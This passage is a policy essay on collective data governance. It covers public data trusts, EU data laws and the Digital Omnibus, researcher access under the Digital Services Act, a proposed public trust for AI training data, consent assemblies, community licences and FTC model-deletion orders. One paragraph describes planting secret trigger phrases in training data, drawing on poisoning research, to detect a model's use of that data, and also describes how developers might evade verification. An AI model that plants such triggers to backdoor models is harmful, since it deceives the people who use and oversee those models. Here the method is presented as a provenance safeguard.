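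Van der Sloot and Keymolen mainly criticise trusts that people choose to join, and not all of their objections apply to public trusts. Huq's plan need not create a new target for hackers, because it leaves the data where they are, but the five-year transfer would create one. The problem with group profiles affects any body that decides for many people at once. Viljoen accepts this problem when she allows the water authority to overrule Cate, as long as its decision properly represents everyone concerned. Van der Sloot and Keymolen leave open whether the people whose data a trust manages should have a representative on the committee that decides on requests for access.

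Low participation is in one respect a less serious problem for a public trust. Huq's would cover every resident from the start, so it would not need to recruit members to gain bargaining power. Residents would still have to help decide how to use the data, and few may want to spend time discussing bicycle records. Barcelona, as Huq describes it, requires a bike-sharing company to give the city its data and lets the public debate the data's use on Decidim, an online platform. Capture is easier if only a few enthusiasts and company representatives join these debates. Pavel suggests citizens' councils and juries, which need only a few people to consider a question carefully.

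### What the European Union adopted

The European Union has gone further than Huq's cities in writing general rules on access to company data. Its main laws on the subject mostly determine who may share or see data that companies have already collected, and give the public little say over whether companies should collect it.

The Data Governance Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, regulates intermediaries that help people and businesses share data voluntarily. An intermediary may not use the data for its own purposes and must keep this service separate from its other business. The Act also provides for "data altruism", in which people make data available for the general good. Neither arrangement requires companies to share data. Open Future's *A closer look at data intermediaries and the risk of platformization* (2022) warned that the Act could encourage profit-seeking intermediaries and further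 concentrate market power.

The Data Act has more force because it lets public bodies demand data from companies in cases of "exceptional need", which include public emergencies and some other situations. After a flood, a city might demand a ride-hailing company's records to find out which roads people could still use. The Act has applied since September 2025, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026).

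About two months later, on 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would narrow this power. Public bodies could demand data only to respond to, mitigate or recover from a public emergency, Digital Policy Alert reports. They could ask for personal data only if other data were insufficient, and companies would replace identifying details with codes where possible. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, public bodies could not send small firms requests about mitigation or recovery. The city could no longer use this power to plan a night bus, though it could still ask for records after a flood.

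According to a working paper from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, the route for non-emergency requests is uncertain and deleting it makes the law simpler. Most of the public purposes that Sadowski and Huq have in mind, such as better transport and fairer treatment of workers, are never emergencies, so the narrower rule would not cover them, although companies would find it easier to follow. Data Stewards' *Is this the end of Business-to-Government (B2G) sharing?* concludes that compulsory sharing is becoming a "last resort" and recommends voluntary partnerships for ordinary public tasks. Relying on such partnerships would leave public bodies dependent on companies' permission, as Sadowski feared cooperatives would be.

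The Omnibus would also repeal the Data Governance Act and move its rules into the Data Act. The digital rights network EDRi complains in *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* (2026) that the Commission is rewriting these laws before anyone has implemented them. The complaint seems fair for the Data Act, since two months is too short to learn much about how public bodies would use their powers. The proposal was not yet law in late 2026. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October, and White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations over the final text would follow.

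Researchers can get data separately under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to give vetted researchers data for studying "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or children. The EU has designated about 25 such services. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that the EU added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit in August 2026.

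A legal right to data access is worth having because companies can withdraw voluntary access whenever they like. Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Twitter, now X, ended free access for academic researchers in 2023 and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle in 2024. The researcher Katrin Weller presented Article 40 as helpful but imperfect in a lecture that Bruns (2026) summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. One difficulty is that the law never defines "data". Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms exploit this by offering aggregated, anonymised datasets whose contents are fixed in advance. These are of limited use to researchers who want to read what people wrote to each other.

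Even generous access would leave companies to decide what data they collect. A researcher might use Article 40 to show that a platform's tracking harms teenagers, and the Commission might then act against the platform. But the researcher cannot order the platform to stop tracking them, or to start recording a harm it has never measured.

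## What the argument means for AI training data

AI developers scrape text and images from the internet, reuse customer records, and pay people to write or rank examples. One person's refusal has even less effect here than it did in Viljoen's tattoo case. In *The Deletion Remedy*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) calculates that the complete works of Shakespeare come to about 1.2 million tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. Shakespeare's works would make up about one part in 11 million of that training data, and one person's few hundred forum posts would make up far less.

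A refusal can still protect the person who makes it. Language models sometimes reproduce training data word for word, so a developer who removes someone's address from the data reduces the risk that the model will reveal it. But the refusal hardly changes what the model can do, and the model's abilities affect even people who supplied no data. For example, an illustrator who has never put her work online may lose customers to a cheaper image model trained on other artists' pictures.

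This alone does not show that anyone has wronged Erin. A young illustrator who learned by studying other artists could also take her customers, and few people would give Erin a say over that. Alan Chan, Herbie Bradley and Nitarshan Rajkumar make a stronger argument in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*. They define the digital commons as humanity's shared intellectual and cultural work in digital form, such as Wikipedia, scientific papers and software. People who get answers from a chatbot may stop visiting the sites that supplied its training data. Stack Exchange, where programmers answer each other's questions, could lose advertising income, and expert forums could lose contributors. The developer collects fees while others bear the cost of producing the material, so everyone who relies on the commons may end up worse off.

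Asking people for fresh permission would be difficult too. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Clicks to Consensus* that a platform wanting to reuse old uploads for generative AI would struggle to find everyone it needed to ask. Some users have closed their accounts, and many photographs show people who never had one.

### What developers must disclose

So far, the law has mainly required developers to describe their data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Under the European Commission's template, providers list the main datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, but not every work. They also need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets rightsholders opt their work out of commercial text and data mining.

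California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must state the sources or owners of the datasets and whether they include copyrighted material or personal information.

Neither law lets the public decide what goes into a model. A newspaper that finds its domain in an EU summary can reserve its rights for the future, but that is another form of individual refusal. Erin, whose work is in no dataset, can only find out where her new competitor's training pictures came from.

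### A public trust for training data

According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, most writing on data governance predates large general-purpose models and deals with personal data. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar proposed a public data trust specifically for training data, and in 2023 they knew of no attempt to build one.

The trust would be a national body in a country with a lot of AI development, such as the United States or Britain. It would continually scrape the web, within the limits of copyright and privacy law, and let users of sites that forbid scraping opt in. It would also collect the ratings and sample answers that paid workers produce to improve models. Companies such as Google and Meta hold emails and other records that outsiders cannot scrape. The trust could invite users to transfer these, or the government could order the companies to hand them over. Such an order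 would be much more intrusive than Huq's plan, which leaves data on the companies' servers.

Commercial developers would pay for the data with a share of their models' revenue. At a 2 per cent royalty, a model that earned $5 billion a year would bring in $100 million. The trust could also require audits, or limit how quickly customers can generate material, to keep poor-quality text from flooding the web. Royalties from image models might pay for grants to artists, much as a Canadian levy on cassettes and CDs does. Erin might receive a grant even though she supplied no data, but she would not qualify under a scheme that paid people for their own data.

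All this depends on knowing what data a developer has used. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar suggest that the trust hide secret pairs in its data, each an unusual phrase followed by a key. A model trained on the data should output the key when given the phrase, and other models almost never should. The proposal builds on research in which altering 0.01 per cent of an image dataset made a model give a chosen caption to a chosen picture. The correct key would show that the developer used the trust's data, but not whether it also used other data.

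To check whether the developer had used other data, the trust would ask it to save copies of the model during training and record which data it used between one copy and the next. The trust would confirm that the first copy was random, so that the developer could not start from a model it had already trained elsewhere. It would then repeat a sample of the training stretches and compare the results with the saved copies, since repeating every stretch would mean training the whole model again. When the comment was published in 2021, no method of choosing the sample came with a formal guarantee against cheating.

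The developer could still pass these checks and then release a different model. If it rents its computers, the company that owns them could compare a digital fingerprint of the released model with that of the approved one. If it runs its own machines, the trust could put secret questions to both models and compare the answers. But Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar concede that the trust can do little if nobody outside the developer has the final weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). This gap is serious because weights are valuable trade secrets, which gives developers a strong reason to withhold them.

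Developers would also need a reason to use the trust instead of scraping the web themselves. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar reject a general ban on scraping because researchers and archivists rely on it. They suggest either a law requiring developers to get the trust's authorisation for commercial training on scraped data, or a voluntary label similar to Fair Trade. The law looks essential, since a label works only if enough customers care about it.

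The trust could also attract developers by offering legal protection. Most web pages carry no licence, so their owners keep all rights by default, but a legislature could empower the trust to license those pages anyway. Artists who had posted work without a licence would then lose some of their control under copyright, in return for a possible grant and some indirect influence over the trustees. Viljoen's water authority imposes the same trade-off on Cate, and some artists would surely object to it.

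### Synthetic data and developers abroad

The trust would have less bargaining power if developers could train on other models' output. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar cite early evidence that this can work, including an experiment in which feedback from a model improved on human feedback alone. They recommend setting up the trust while developers still need human data. The trust's licences could also require a developer to pay royalties on any new model it trained on a licensed model's output. The trust would have no such contract with a developer who used output from an unlicensed model.

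Developers in other countries are probably a bigger problem, and the proposal does not explain how a national trust would deal with them. A foreign company could scrape the same websites, pay nothing and undercut developers who pay royalties. A legislature could require a licence for every model sold in its market, wherever the model was trained. This might work against a large company with many customers in that market, although the company would have to open its training records to another country's public body. It would be much less effective against a model whose weights anyone can download.

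The trust's income could also bias its judgement. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar want it to have the independence of a central bank, and suggest funding it partly from royalties so that a government cannot cut off its money. But royalties rise as AI products replace more human work, so the trust would have a financial reason to keep granting licences, as Huq's city would. The proposal leaves most details of the trust's governance, including how the public could make the trustees refuse a licence, to whoever sets it up.

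### Assemblies and community licences

In a consent assembly, a group of ordinary people would consider one purpose for which companies want data. Kyi and colleagues propose that organisers invite perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 people at random and then draw 30 to 200 members by lot from those willing to serve, so that the group resembles the population. After hearing from companies and independent experts and discussing the purpose, members could accept it, refuse it or set conditions.

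In one of Kyi and colleagues' scenarios, a start-up wants to buy images that people have uploaded to several platforms and use them to train a generative model. The assembly includes people who never uploaded anything, since they may appear in others' pictures. It refuses, mainly because users could not have known about generative AI when they agreed to share their data. Both the assembly and its decision are invented, so the refusal is not evidence of what real people would decide. The paper's evidence from real assemblies is more general. In one study it cites, more than 90 per cent of members supported three-quarters of the proposed policies.

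Some of the assembly's rules would need revising. Only a regulator or a company could request an assembly, so Erin and other illustrators could not call one themselves. The assembly would send on a recommendation only if at least 75 per cent of members agreed. If 60 of 100 members opposed selling the images, the assembly would send none, and it is unclear whether the start-up could then go ahead. Regulators and companies could also depart from a recommendation if they explained why. An assembly might therefore be more useful as part of a public trust, where it could tell the trustees which licences to refuse and the trustees could enforce the decision.

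The community licences in *Terms of Care* come closer to a trial, because real organisations wrote them. Three disability organisations, representing people with dwarfism or visual impairments, each assembled 400 photographs showing their members as they wanted AI systems to depict them. The researchers interviewed one project leader from each organisation, taught them about licensing, and guided them through a worksheet based on Creative Commons, a set of standard licences for sharing work.

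All three leaders chose a licence that requires users to give credit and share adaptations on the same terms, then added their own conditions. The leader of a Kenyan organisation for people with visual impairments allowed AI training but prohibited altering the pictures, because people had previously turned images of disabled people into memes. An organisation for people with dwarfism excluded all pharmaceutical and entertainment uses. It had long refused to let companies use its materials to market treatments, because its members did not want to appear as people who needed changing. A randomly selected national assembly could easily overlook such a concern.

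These photographs may also give the organisations more leverage than Erin would have, if developers have few other good pictures of the organisations' members. A developer could still ignore the collection and scrape worse pictures. Three leaders in the study wrote terms that reflected their organisations' values, but the study did not test whether developers would follow them. The Kenyan leader asked whether the terms were "just suggestions in the hope" that users would respect them. Small charities can rarely afford to monitor AI companies, let alone sue them.

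### Deleting models

Regulators in the United States have sometimes ordered companies to destroy models they built from misused data, a remedy called model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement. It responds to the doubt raised at the 2018 workshop about whether data can be removed once a company has trained a model on it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, first used the remedy in its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, which had to delete the Facebook data and any algorithms that came "in whole or in part" from them. In 2021 the FTC issued a similar order against Everalbum, a photo storage company that had trained face recognition software on users' pictures and kept the pictures of people who had closed their accounts. It later issued orders against Weight Watchers, the camera maker Ring, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid and others. Wilf-Townsend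 lists two more from January 2025, against the data companies Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics.

The FTC has not sought the deletion of models every time it could. In 2023 it accused Amazon of unlawfully keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa devices, but let the company keep the models it had trained on them. Amazon had to stop training on recordings only once it was legally obliged to delete them. Private litigants have also asked for deletion. *The New York Times* wants a court to order the destruction of OpenAI models trained on its articles, relying on a copyright provision that lets judges order the destruction of equipment used to make unlawful copies.

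No statute requires the FTC to order model deletion, and when Wilf-Townsend wrote, no court had ruled on when it is appropriate. The agency has mostly obtained it through settlements, and most of the orders date from the Biden administration. Later commissioners can therefore stop seeking it without changing any law. In a 2025 review for Jotwell, Kaminski suggests that commissioners may have been trying to replace powers they were losing, since in 2021 the Supreme Court restricted the FTC's ability to recover money from companies.

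Wilf-Townsend's main objection is that the usual wording amounts to a rule of "no bad bytes", under which a company can be made to delete a whole model if any of its training data was unlawful. Suppose a company uses a million X-rays to train a model that finds fractures, and 100 of them came from a clinic that had no right to share them. If every X-ray contributed equally to a model worth $10 million, those 100 would account for $1,000. Traditional disgorgement, which makes wrongdoers give up their gains, would take about that much. Deletion would destroy the whole model, and hospitals would lose a useful tool. Anyone with a small claim could also use the threat of deletion to extract a large settlement.

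But the number of records is only a rough guide to their value. If the 100 X-rays were the only ones that showed a rare fracture in children, they might account for nearly all the model's ability to find it. Wilf-Townsend would have courts estimate how much of a model's value comes from the unlawful data. Courts would then consider how culpable the company was, who would suffer from deletion and whether a narrower remedy would work. Kaminski worries that arguments over value would undo a major benefit of deletion, which is that nobody has to put a price on a loss of privacy.

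A proportionality test could also make individual refusal weak again. Suppose all million X-rays were unlawful and came from 10,000 clinics, 100 from each. A clinic that sued alone could show that it had supplied only 0.01 per cent of the data, even though all of the data was unlawful. Wilf-Townsend accepts that deletion might be justified if a developer had infringed copyright in a huge portion of its training data. Courts would therefore have to consider such claims together, and a regulator or public trust would be better placed to bring them than a single clinic.

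Christina Lee, a legal scholar, objects that deletion often does not fit the harm. According to Kaminski's review, Lee thinks the FTC has been using two different remedies under one name. The Cambridge Analytica order dealt with data the company had obtained wrongfully. In the Rite Aid case, the FTC also objected to how the company used face recognition, which had wrongly identified customers as criminals. Lee compares deletion in cases like Rite Aid's to a product recall, which happens because a product is dangerous, whether or not its parts were obtained unlawfully.

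Deletion may also harm the wrong people. One company may build a general model, another adapt it and a third sell it to hospitals or shops. Destroying the general model could harm thousands of businesses that did nothing wrong, while the company that misused it carries on with another model. Lee notes that product recalls usually start with warnings and small repairs, then escalate to stopping sales and giving refunds. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Lee (2026) discuss comparable steps for AI, including court orders that restrict a model's use, further training to correct its behaviour, and machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data.

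Lee's distinction matters for Ben because, if Adam posted his picture willingly, there may be no unlawful data to justify deleting the police tool. A regulator with recall powers could instead act on the harm to Ben and make the police stop using the tool until its maker fixed it.
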